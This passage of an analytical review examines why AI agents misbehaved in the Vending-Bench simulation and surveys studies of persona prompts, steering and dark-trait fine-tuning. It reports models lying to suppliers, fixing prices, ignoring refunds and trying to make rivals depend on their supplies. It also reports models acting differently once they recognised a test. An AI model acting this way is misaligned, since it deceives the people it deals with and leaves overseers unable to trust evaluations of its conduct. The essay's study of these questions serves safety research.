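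The models' clearest attempts to control others involved supplies, though cartels also give their members some control over what customers pay. The practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview included using a rival's dependence on their goods to dictate its prices. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 describing its plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being told to and, according to TechFeed, offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' summary of the September results mentions nothing similar for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7.

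Even these cases don't show a model seeking power for its own sake. Fable 5 called its plan an opportunity to profit, and a seller benefits when a neighboring rival has to charge high prices for the same drinks. The last days of the simulated year would make a good test, because power over a competitor can hardly raise the final balance by then. A model that still gave up money to keep that power would be pursuing something other than profit. Nobody seems to have reported a model doing this.

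### How much the goal explains

The goal of a high balance explains Sol's betrayal without reference to its character. Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always buy the cheapest, which Andon Labs says is nearly true in the Arena. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If one seller drops to $2.14 while the others keep their word, it sells all 300 and makes $192, nearly three times as much. The others can then cut their prices too.

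All the models were scored the same way, so the goal doesn't explain why some took such opportunities and others didn't. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made 68% more than Opus 5.5, which did. GPT-6 Sol also lied and made nearly as much as Astra. Lying can lower the price a model pays for a soda, but a model that runs its business well enough doesn't seem to need to lie.

Refunds are a similar case. Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and effort, with no clear penalty. Over the six Arena games it paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game. Sol still won, according to TechRepublic. Much of the misconduct seems to have been unnecessary, as in the text games, where an artificial conscience removed most of an agent's extra power while lowering its score only slightly.

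A defender of the goals view could fairly answer that a model only has to believe that cheating is profitable. This would explain Opus 5's refunds. But the models presumably also differ in what they are willing to do for money. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time.

### Whether the instruction creates a character

The phrase "whatever it takes" also suggests what kind of character the model is playing. In films and novels, a man who gets that order from his boss rarely goes on to pay every refund. The instructions don't describe Charles Paxton's personality, so a model may assume he is a stock ruthless businessman, much as it would infer from one incriminating sentence that Jonas is the kind of man to keep quiet about Marta's mistake.

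Some of Fable 5's reasoning does read like a stock crook's. It considered proposing fixed prices to a rival and noted that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". But earlier in the same run it had ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Fable 5 behaved less like a crook than like someone who thinks of himself as honest and keeps finding reasons to make an exception, and Andon Labs interprets it the same way.

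The model could also simply read "whatever it takes" as permission to lie, just as the requests for insecure code in the fine-tuning experiments gave permission to write it. If so, its lies in the simulation may reveal little about how it would treat suppliers under ordinary instructions.

One could test this by softening the wording of the instruction without changing how the model is scored. If the lies stopped, the phrase was responsible, whether the model took it as a character to play or as permission to lie. If they continued, the goal or the model's own habits would be more likely causes. No published Vending-Bench runs seem to use a milder instruction or an explicit ethical rule, which is a serious gap because the change would be easy to make.

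The nearest thing to a milder version is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions told it to generate profits, but the part Anthropic published didn't tell it to do whatever it took. It wasn't ruthless at all. Anthropic later recalled that it lost money and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. But it was also a much weaker model and had real customers, so the result doesn't show that the milder wording made the difference.

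An explicit rule did help in a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which concerns AI systems that manage other AI systems. TechRepublic reports that a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in the models tested. The finding is useful to a company deploying an agent, but it does little to show what caused the misconduct, because a ban changes the goal, the character the prompt suggests and the rules of the game at once.

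### Whether the models were playing a game

Some models evidently know that Vending-Bench is a simulation. Manthorpe partly explains Opus 4.6's behavior by citing Andon Labs, whose researchers wrote that models are known to misbehave when they believe they are in a simulation, and that "it seems likely that Claude had figured out that was the case here". Fable 5 was more explicit when it considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

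The lies may mean very little if the models see the simulation as a game, since people who betray an ally in a board game don't usually go on to cheat their suppliers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts this comparison. In TechFeed's summary of his argument, people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that models can likewise tell a benchmark from a real business. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July games knew they were in a simulation and deceived each other anyway.

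But recognising the simulation doesn't always make a model more ruthless. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about punishments that might be built into it, and once turned down a price-fixing deal as risky and "probably against the rules". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the benchmark. It treated failing suppliers as traps and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, haggled weakly and came twelfth.

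Greater awareness of being tested also does not seem to go with more collusion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 32% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Between the same two models, collusion fell from every Arena game to none. The audits used other scenarios and the increase is small, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that models collude because they know it is a game. Stronger evidence would have to come from experiments that change whether the model thinks the consequences are real.

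Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused some acts that seemed more benign to the researchers. Another explanation for this pattern, which Andon Labs calls speculative, is that the model avoided whatever was easiest to detect. A more mundane possibility is that safety training covers obvious crimes such as insurance fraud more thoroughly than the details of competition law.

### What changes from one model to the next

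The task stayed much the same, so most of the differences between models presumably come from their training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more". Opus 4.6 and 4.7 schemed, Opus 4.8 mostly didn't, Fable 5 partly returned to scheming, and Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but still lied. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra never lied, while GPT-6 Sol, which costs about an eighth as much to run, was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

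Andon Labs thinks that models learn to misbehave when their training rewards it. This is plausible, because a model practising on scored tasks will sometimes cheat and score higher for it. But Andon Labs infers this explanation from how the models behave. Each result also rests on a handful of runs, and the models being compared faced different rivals in the Arena. Opus 5 played against a model that proposed a cartel, whereas neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded.

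Opus 4.8's good conduct may also be partly due to poor business sense. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. A model without cheap goods can't make its rivals depend on them. But poor business sense wouldn't explain why it stopped inventing quotes, since inventing them takes no business skill.

Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but kept lying, and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers but didn't collude. These results don't fit well with the idea that some models have a single ruthless character and others lack it, because lying, collusion and attempts at control should then rise and fall together. The results are closer to those of the fine-tuning experiments, in which training a model on one vice led to others unevenly.

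Developers may also be correcting particular kinds of misconduct after outsiders report them. According to a post about Opus 4.8 listed by Backlist, Andon Labs' findings played a small part in the model's development. If developers are making such corrections, better conduct on Vending-Bench is weaker evidence of better conduct elsewhere. A model can also do well in its developer's own tests and badly on Vending-Bench. TechFeed notes that Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models five days before Andon Labs published the broken truces and invented quotes.

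## Whether a persona prompt changes choices or only words

The models in the vending-machine simulation lied and fixed prices although nobody had given them a ruthless character. Giving a model such a character takes one line of text, but that line might change only how the model describes itself. The three views lead to different predictions. If the Assistant is acting, a persona prompt should affect what the model says about itself more than what it decides. If a character brings its other traits with it, a model told to be agreeable or ruthless should also act as such people do. If a model's choices depend mainly on its goals, describing a personality should affect those choices much less than telling the model what to achieve.

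### Agreeable in the questionnaire

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after seeing a user's contrary opinion. Changing its answer to agree with the user counts as sycophancy. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence in its answers was justified. None of the tasks measured power-seeking, and none of the personas was ambitious or ruthless.

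Models with an agreeable persona rated themselves as far more agreeable, but hardly gave way to the user more often. The headline figures are 3.95 for the self-report and 0.03 for sycophancy. They come from a logistic regression, which works backwards from the model's answers to the prompt it had:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{persona})}{1 - p(\text{persona})} = a + \beta x$$

Here $x$ is a score measured in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is how strongly that score predicts whether the model had the agreeable persona. If the chance is 50% at an average score, a self-rating one standard deviation higher raises it to 98%, because $e^{3.95}$ is about 52 and the odds go from 1:1 to 52:1. A sycophancy score one standard deviation higher raises the chance to just under 51%, and the p-value for sycophancy was 0.67, far from significant.

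The null result is less clear than those figures suggest. Han and colleagues worded the persona in three ways, and the figure for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with some results statistically significant. At 0.32, the guess improves from 50% to about 58%, which is still tiny compared with the effect on the questionnaire. A persona with strong self-control likewise raised the models' ratings of their own self-control but left their card-playing about the same.

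The study also tested each model without any special persona, under 27 slightly different settings, to see whether its reported traits went with differences in its behaviour. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with around 5% expected by chance. Of the significant links, 52% ran in the direction known from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model's description of itself was therefore of some use in predicting its behaviour, but not in predicting the direction of that behaviour.

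This counts somewhat against the idea that characters come with their usual traits, since agreeable people do tend to give in. But dropping a moral judgement because a stranger disagrees is only fairly loosely related to being kind. Agreeable personas have more effect on choices that involve agreeableness more directly. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues found that agreeable personas led GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the simulated job negotiations of *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), agreeable candidates reached agreement with the employer much more often than disagreeable ones.

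Human personality, too, may predict choices only in some settings. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* cites a 2011 study by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which people's personalities predicted their moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma with real payments, but not in a hypothetical one. Han and colleagues gave their models only hypothetical tasks.

### When a model's description of itself predicts its conduct

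Broad traits predict particular acts poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20, so the questionnaires could be at fault. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the broad statements with specific ones. They asked a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious. They tested 11 models on much the same tasks.

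When the question and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was 0.40, excluding the test of social bias, where the correlation was negative. The Big Five questionnaire barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions.

Then the researchers put the task in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty, it only fell from 0.67 to 0.53. When the tasks were pooled, two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link. In the others, much of the agreement between what the model said and what it did seems to have come from the model staying consistent with what it had already written, such as "I intend to hold my ground".

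They also tried 30 personas, chosen for variety in background, job and personality. The personas made the models' self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But they didn't restore the link between words and conduct in any of the nine models that had lost it. The personas may still have changed behaviour, because a persona could change both what a model says and what it does in ways that don't match.

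Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason inside the models in a risk-taking experiment, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four small open models by adding a direction to their activations, using the same direction while the models answered questionnaires and while they played two games. One was the card game, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon for points and risks bursting it. The researchers counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random directions.

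The researchers built some directions from descriptions of a risk-taking personality, such as a person who loves thrills and adventure, and others from the model's own bold and cautious moves. The directions built from descriptions changed the self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations that used a game instead. The directions built from moves changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak effects on the self-report. A direction taken from one game also kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If a general risk-taking character were behind the bold moves in the card game, the direction taken from those moves should also have made the model pump the balloon more in the other game.

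Instructions that named the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", produced directions that changed both words and behaviour, though the effect on behaviour met the threshold in only 11 of 16 cases. When the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, so much of it came from something simpler than an appetite for risk. An instruction to turn over many cards may partly work by making large numbers more likely.

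Finally, they combined a direction $B$ that changes behaviour with a direction $S$ that changes the self-report:

$$v \propto (1-w)\,B + s\,w\,S$$

The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two, and $s$ is either 1 or −1. The model's words and conduct usually moved in the same direction when $s = 1$, but when $s = -1$ they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model with $s = -1$ could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, which would mislead an auditor who relied on a questionnaire.

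All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the games involved single decisions. Steering also differs from prompting, though Kocielnik and colleagues report a similar ranking when they put the same kinds of material into prompts. If the same pattern holds for ambitious personas, a model told that it craves status may agree with every statement on the questionnaire and then act just as it did before.

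### A Machiavellian prompt that raised deception

An older experiment found almost the reverse. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2024) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a scene in which you are in a house with another person. One room contains something cheap and another something extremely expensive, and only you know which is which. The other person wants to look at the expensive item and asks you where it is. In a variant, you choose which of two boxes to label as the valuable one. Hagendorff ran the scenes with and without a passage meant to induce Machiavellianism.

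| Model and task | Deceptive answers without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, recommending a room | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, labelling a box | 22.9% | 90.8% |
| ChatGPT, recommending a room | 9.2% | 53.3% |
| ChatGPT, labelling a box | 35.8% | 49.2% |

The jump for GPT-4 is very large, and the model was choosing between two actions. The person in the scene wasn't a thief and only wanted to look, so the lie protected nothing. The lie looks more like a way of behaving than a plan to gain something.

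However, the passage did more than describe a trait. The model had to imagine that its wealth was at stake and that other people were its rivals, then write about 100 words on how it would outmanoeuvre them, by unethical means if necessary. The passage also set the opening words of the reply so that the model began by agreeing, because both models otherwise tended to refuse. The scene with the valuable item followed in the same prompt.

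The model had to write a paragraph of scheming in its own voice before it chose a room or a box. Kocielnik and colleagues found that such text can pull a model's behaviour towards it within the same conversation, and a hundred words of the model's own plotting is far stronger evidence of which character is speaking than an adjective would be. The passage never mentions lying, but its themes of wealth and rivals fit well with a scene about an extremely expensive item. Hagendorff compared the passage only with no passage. Adding a harmless writing exercise of the same length and form would have helped to separate the effect of the Machiavellian content from the effect of the rest of the procedure.

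### Pacifists, sociopaths, doves and hawks

Two wargame studies from 2024 seem to contradict each other. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. To see whether personality mattered, they described all members of a simulated team as either "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". They found no statistically significant difference in the teams' actions with any of the models.

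In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), two fictional countries want the same province. A language model played each leader as either a dove or a hawk, with 20 games for each pairing. War broke out once between two doves, four times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. The increase from one war to four could easily be luck, since a gap that size would turn up about one time in three if replacing one dove with a hawk made no difference. The increase from four to 14 is unlikely to be luck.

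Hogan and Brennen note that their result conflicts with the earlier one and stress that their game was open-ended. Its leaders could propose anything, whereas the teams in the Taiwan game picked from 21 listed actions. That may matter, but other differences between the two designs seem at least as important.

One difference is the wording of the personas. The hawk's instructions told the leader to pursue the national aim "even if it requires starting a war", and the dove's told it to "avoid war at all costs". The study then counted wars, so these instructions set a policy on the outcome being measured without describing the leader's character. "Aggressive sociopath" describes a character, and the model has to work out what such a person would do about a carrier group and Chinese militia boats.

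The Taiwan game also gave every team the same orders, whether its members were pacifists or sociopaths. The President's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues took these priorities out of the briefing, the models' choices in the first half of the game changed. The choices were therefore affected by a team's objectives but not by its personality, as the goals view would predict.

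In the Taiwan game, a single model wrote the discussion for a team of six. The simulated players made short statements and almost never disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as a farcical harmony. The model may well make six sociopaths just as agreeable. In Hogan and Brennen's game, by contrast, each leader was a separate agent with its own persona.

Their result has its own weakness, because another model acted as referee. It read both leaders' plans and wrote a story of the following year, and it was told to include unexpected consequences. A war could therefore come from the referee's tendency to write dramatic events as much as from a leader's decision, and a plan that mentions being ready for war makes that kind of story more likely. They advise against taking the raw frequencies too seriously.

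Nobody seems to have rerun the game with the aggressive sociopath in charge of Crimsonia and no mention of war in the prompt, though it would be simple to do. If peace held, the wording of the hawk persona probably caused the original result.

### Selfish personas in bargaining and resource games

Games about money and shared resources are better suited to questions about ambition, because selfishness visibly affects who gets what. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), language models bargained as buyers and sellers with personas such as competitive, cunning, cooperative and altruistic. Competitive sellers won 65% of about 250 games and altruistic ones 15%. Competitive sellers also got an average price of 55.96, 28% more than the 43.63 altruistic sellers got. They did best against altruistic or cooperative buyers.

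These personas clearly changed an outcome that matters to both sides. But the only real decision in a bargaining game is how hard to push on price, and describing a character as "competitive" more or less tells the model to push hard.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied what happens when such a character is in charge. Eight agents harvest a shared stock for up to six rounds. After each harvest, what is left grows by a random factor that averages 2, up to a maximum of 100 units. If the stock falls too low, the game ends. The amount each agent can take while letting the stock recover fully is

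$$\psi = \frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho} = \frac{100 \times 2 - 100}{8 \times 2} = 6.25$$

where $S$ is the current stock, $M$ the maximum, $\rho$ the growth factor and $k$ the number of agents. A leader proposes a policy for the group, reports on the harvest and opens the discussion. The leaders' personas differed in how much weight they gave to their own gain and to everyone else's. An individualistic leader mostly cares about its own, and a competitive one also wants the others to have less. The table shows the results for groups of GPT-4o agents with a single permanent leader.

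| Leader's persona | Leader's harvest per round | Rounds survived (of 6) | Total harvest of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 | 5.2 | 182 |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 5.8 | 221 |
| Individualistic | 9.1 | 3.2 | 165 |
| Competitive | 34.7 | 1.1 | 101 |

The competitive leader took about a third of the stock at once, and the game was usually over after the first round. It still seems to have collected more over a whole game than the prosocial leader, roughly 38 units against about 28 when the averages are multiplied. The other agents ended up worse off. However, groups with no leader lasted only 1.9 rounds on average, so neutral agents could also deplete the stock without a competitive leader.

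When the agents could vote, they mostly chose prosocial or altruistic leaders, and competitive candidates often got no votes. Every candidate had to publish an agenda, and voters could evidently recognize the competitive candidates from theirs. A more useful test of ambition would be whether a competitive candidate learns to write a generous agenda and then empties the stock after winning. The researchers put the candidates on the ballot in this game, so no persona had to seek office.

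Selfish leaders had the opposite effect in Port of Mars, a game in which members of a colony divide their effort between their own goals and the upkeep of the habitat. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), groups survived least often under the most altruistic leaders. Faulkner and colleagues summarise a suggested explanation, that selfish leaders were better at pressuring others to contribute to upkeep. If so, that pressure is closer to a use of power than anything in the harvesting game. What the leader who preferred others to have less said in discussion didn't necessarily match its actions, so its words would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

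Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, prompted agents to hold or reject particular values, including power, without giving them characters. Their simulated community has 25 GPT-4o agents that work in shared factories, message each other, and can give resources away or attack one another. An agent that runs out of resources disappears. Betrayal and deception both rose with the emphasis on power (correlation 0.87 for each) and fell when agents were prompted not to value it.

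A correlation that high means betrayal rose consistently with the emphasis on power, but it doesn't show that betrayal became common. Cooperation also rose with the emphasis on power (0.67), perhaps because an attack is safer with an ally. GPT-5 sorted the behaviour into categories, including power-seeking, and the researchers warn that it may share biases with the GPT-4o agents it was judging. Even so, this is the best evidence that a general instruction can change what agents do. The prompt gave the agents a value to live by without telling them to betray anyone, and they worked out that betrayal served that value.

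Sometimes a model's conduct changes, but much less than its tone. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used steering to make a model more altruistic in a game about making amends. The model's replies were rated three times as altruistic as before, but it offered only 50% more money.

### What makes a prompt reach a choice

How directly a prompt dictates a choice seems to be the best predictor of whether its persona will affect that choice. At one extreme, the prompt tells the model what to choose. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes an "exploitative hardliner" for the Prisoner's Dilemma, gives it scores such as 7 out of 7 for exploiting trust, and then tells it to prefer betraying the other player whenever that improves its relative payoff. The greedy persona in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) is instructed to "Always choose the highest resource amounts possible" and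 given a quantity to take on each turn. A model that complies would presumably have followed the same rule without the character, so isolating the character's effect would require comparing the full prompt with the rule on its own.

Trait words alone can also change choices if the task calls for exactly the behaviour the word describes. "Competitive" is enough to affect haggling over price. "Agreeable" is enough to get cooperation, but mostly not enough to change a moral judgement. Much depends on how many steps of reasoning separate the character from the act. In the Taiwan game, several steps separated the aggressive sociopaths from the act, and a President's orders pointed in another direction.

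Giving a model values or objectives changes its behaviour more than giving it traits. The hawks, the competitive leaders and the agents told to value power all had goals to pursue, and they behaved differently as a result. Describing a model as thrill-seeking or sociopathic gave it only a temperament and hardly changed its conduct. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different models and games, but it favours the view that goals drive the change over the view that a few words of description make a model adopt a whole character with all its usual habits.

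The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models carry a persona into action more faithfully, as one might expect because they can work out what the character would do. In the study by Han and colleagues, the links between self-report and behaviour had the same direction as in humans no more often than chance in the small models, but 82% of the time in the largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion weights. In the first follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues, the Qwen 235B model had one of the strongest links between intention and conduct within a conversation (0.72), but the link disappeared in a new conversation (−0.14), the biggest fall of any model.

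A more capable model may play a selfish character more cleverly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examined strategies that models wrote for repeated games when told to be selfish. Gemini's selfish strategies often cooperated in the first round, and every model's selfish strategies almost always betrayed the others in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), an early Claude model playing a selfish investor sent its partner 20% of its money in a single game and 66% in a repeated one. The study treats this as inconsistency, but a calculating egoist would also invest more in a partner who can pay him back next time.

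A count of selfish moves can miss a patient schemer, but it can also wrongly flag an agent that is only taking enough to survive. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of smaller models often survived longer in a rich environment when prompted to be selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

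Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025. No one seems to have given the same ruthless persona to an old model and a current one in a game long enough for patience to help. That comparison would be the natural way to find out whether better reasoning makes a model act more like the villain it is told to play, or whether better training makes it act less like one.

What Jonas does to get the Leeds office would probably depend on how the prompt is worded. If it says "You are ambitious", he could tell Marta about the old sales figures or keep quiet, and the model's ordinary habits may well determine which. "You will do anything for this job" nearly tells him what to choose, so it is more likely to produce a betrayal, but that betrayal would be weaker evidence of ambition. The same problem affects the experiments with competitive leaders and with agents that valued power, because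 the personas' instructions had already told them to want the power they were offered.

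## Whether a ruthless character can be made to last

The persona prompts that changed a model's choices mostly changed one kind of choice in one game. A ruthless person stays ruthless across jobs and years. To resemble that person, a model would have to be ruthless in situations that no instruction or training example mentioned, and still be ruthless after a long stretch of ordinary work. Researchers have tried to make the trait generalize this broadly with fine-tuning and steering. They know less about how long it lasts, and much of what they know comes from observing characters that weakened over time.

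### Training on questionnaire answers

Before Lulla and colleagues gave any model dark traits, they tested 318 human volunteers. People who scored high on these traits differed most from the others in how they felt about suffering, which troubled them less or even pleased them.

In one game, players spent tokens to seize resources from a computer opponent and tried to hold them for as long as possible. How long a player held them barely predicted their dark score. The game needs many rounds of feedback and had revealed little about people, so the researchers left it out when they tested models. They therefore did not test whether their dark models would seize resources.

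The researchers took their training data from older personality questionnaires. The set for Machiavellianism had 36 statements, each paired with the answer an extreme scorer would give, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The sets for narcissism and psychopathy had 40 and 64, though OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements for its own models. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on each set and on all three combined. They also trained "light" versions on the reversed answers, making 56 fine-tuned models in all. Half the training answers agreed with the statement and half disagreed, so a model couldn't acquire the dark traits just by learning to agree.

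The tests included the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets, and 20 moral dilemmas. In half of the dilemmas, the harmful act, such as testing a cosmetic on animals, is wrong both by the usual moral rules and by its consequences. In the other half the two conflict, as when the animals are needed for an AIDS cure. The models also played the sender in the message game, where they had three chances to tell a selfish lie and three to tell a truth that helped the receiver while giving up little or nothing themselves.

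| Training | Machiavellianism (1–5) | Narcissism (1–5) | Psychopathy (1–5) | Accepts harm that both theories forbid | Accepts harm when they conflict | Selfish lies (of 3) | Helpful truths (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
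| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

Whichever trait the researchers trained, psychopathy rose the most, by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Even training for narcissism raised psychopathy more than it raised narcissism. This is what one would expect if a model given one dark trait takes on a generally dark character. The training also affected moral choices that the questionnaires did not describe.

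The change in lying was much smaller. Machiavellian models told an average of 0.4 more lies in three trials than untrained ones. The narcissistic models lied the most, but they also withheld helpful truths more often, even though withholding them gained the models little or nothing. That looks more like spite or carelessness than ambition.

Lulla and colleagues emphasise how closely the language models resemble people with dark personality traits, but the human evidence on narcissism is weak. The finding that narcissistic people lie more, which the narcissistic language models are supposed to mirror, comes from a statistical model of narcissism that predicted new people's scores slightly worse than guessing the average would have.

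They also stress that the training answers contained no explicit instruction to deceive or do harm. But the Machiavellian set had the models agree with "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught" and "I want to be rich and powerful someday". The training data also told the model that its job was to simulate personality profiles and emulate the matching behaviour. A model that accepts more harm after this training has arguably followed that instruction. If the tests included the same instruction, the results could show the model playing a trained role as easily as a changed character. Running the tests without it would help to tell which.

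The results also don't show that the character lasts. In every test, the model answered a hypothetical question with a number, and no test measured power-seeking. The researchers acknowledge that the models had become poor at following instructions and at general use because they had overfitted to the short answers in the training data. These models probably couldn't have handled a long task such as running a vending machine for a year.

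### Exploiting people without lying to them

If fine-tuning brings out a single dark character, strengthening that character inside the model should bring out all its vices at once. *Exploitation Without Deception* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements twice, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They searched its activations for the features that differed most between the two sets of responses. They chose three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", and strengthened them while the model answered questions about 12 short scenes.

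The average answer rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the darkest. The model became much more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work (both from 2 to 4), and to let a misunderstanding stand when it benefited (from 2 to 3.6). The last case is very close to Jonas's situation, and a Jonas steered this way would probably keep quiet about Marta's old sales figures. But the scores for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1.

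The paper concludes that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms. It also cites a similar message game in which steering had no effect, but that game probably couldn't have detected one. The model's answers stayed the same even when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model kept recommending the same option, so its own payoff evidently didn't affect its answer.

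The two scenes about deception are better evidence. With the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 answers averaged 4.83, or 58 out of 60 points, so neither of these two answers can have been below 3. A prompt could therefore change these answers even though the steering didn't. Still, the evidence comes from two questions about imaginary situations in one model. The paper suggests that safety training has protected honesty more thoroughly than it has discouraged taking advantage of people, which seems plausible.

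Some of the paper's other results are weaker than they look. It reports a standardised effect of 10.62 on the scenes, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The figure is so high because five runs of the same model give nearly identical answers. The actual change was about three quarters of a point. Steering the model toward the dark features raised the share of forbidden harms it accepted from 20% to 48%, but steering it *away* from them also raised the share, to 40%. If steering in either direction makes a model accept more harm, the dilemmas may partly measure how much steering disrupts the model. The fine-tuning study used the same kind of dilemma, so its figure of 54% deserves some caution too.

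The "manipulation and control" feature increased exploitation but not aggression, while "acting without consequences" made the model more likely to retaliate against an insult and to ignore bullying. Together the three features raised the average by 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), although the paper says the combined effect was larger than the sum.

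A model's scores for dark traits can increase together on a questionnaire even when its choices show some of those traits and not others. Lying and collusion likewise didn't go together in the vending-machine simulation. This isn't very reassuring about power, though, because people can rise a long way by using others' mistakes and taking credit for their work, without telling an outright lie.

### Measuring a trait inside the model

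Persona vectors are directions like those used for steering. Researchers can use them to check, without relying on a model's answers, whether training has changed its character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues found persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in 2025 by prompting a model to show each trait and then to suppress it.

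Once a researcher has such a vector, measuring a change in character takes one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the vector, scaled to length 1, and $\bar h$ is the model's average activation on a fixed set of questions, measured before and after training. If fine-tuning moves the average position along the evil direction from 1 to 4, the shift is 3, and we would expect nastier answers to questions unrelated to the training. The vectors did predict the personality changes that followed narrow fine-tuning. Adding the evil vector also made a model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment. According to *The Assistant Axis*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed steering a model during training to keep an unwanted trait from growing.

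*Where is the Mind?* uses persona vectors to explain why the effects of narrow training can spread. Moving the whole model towards "evil" may be a more efficient way to fit thousands of examples of insecure code than learning only to write insecure code. The paper also suggests that a persona vector works like a gate, opening up a broad range of behaviour the model had already learned. That would explain how 36 answers could have such a large effect, since the model would not have to learn the behaviour from them.

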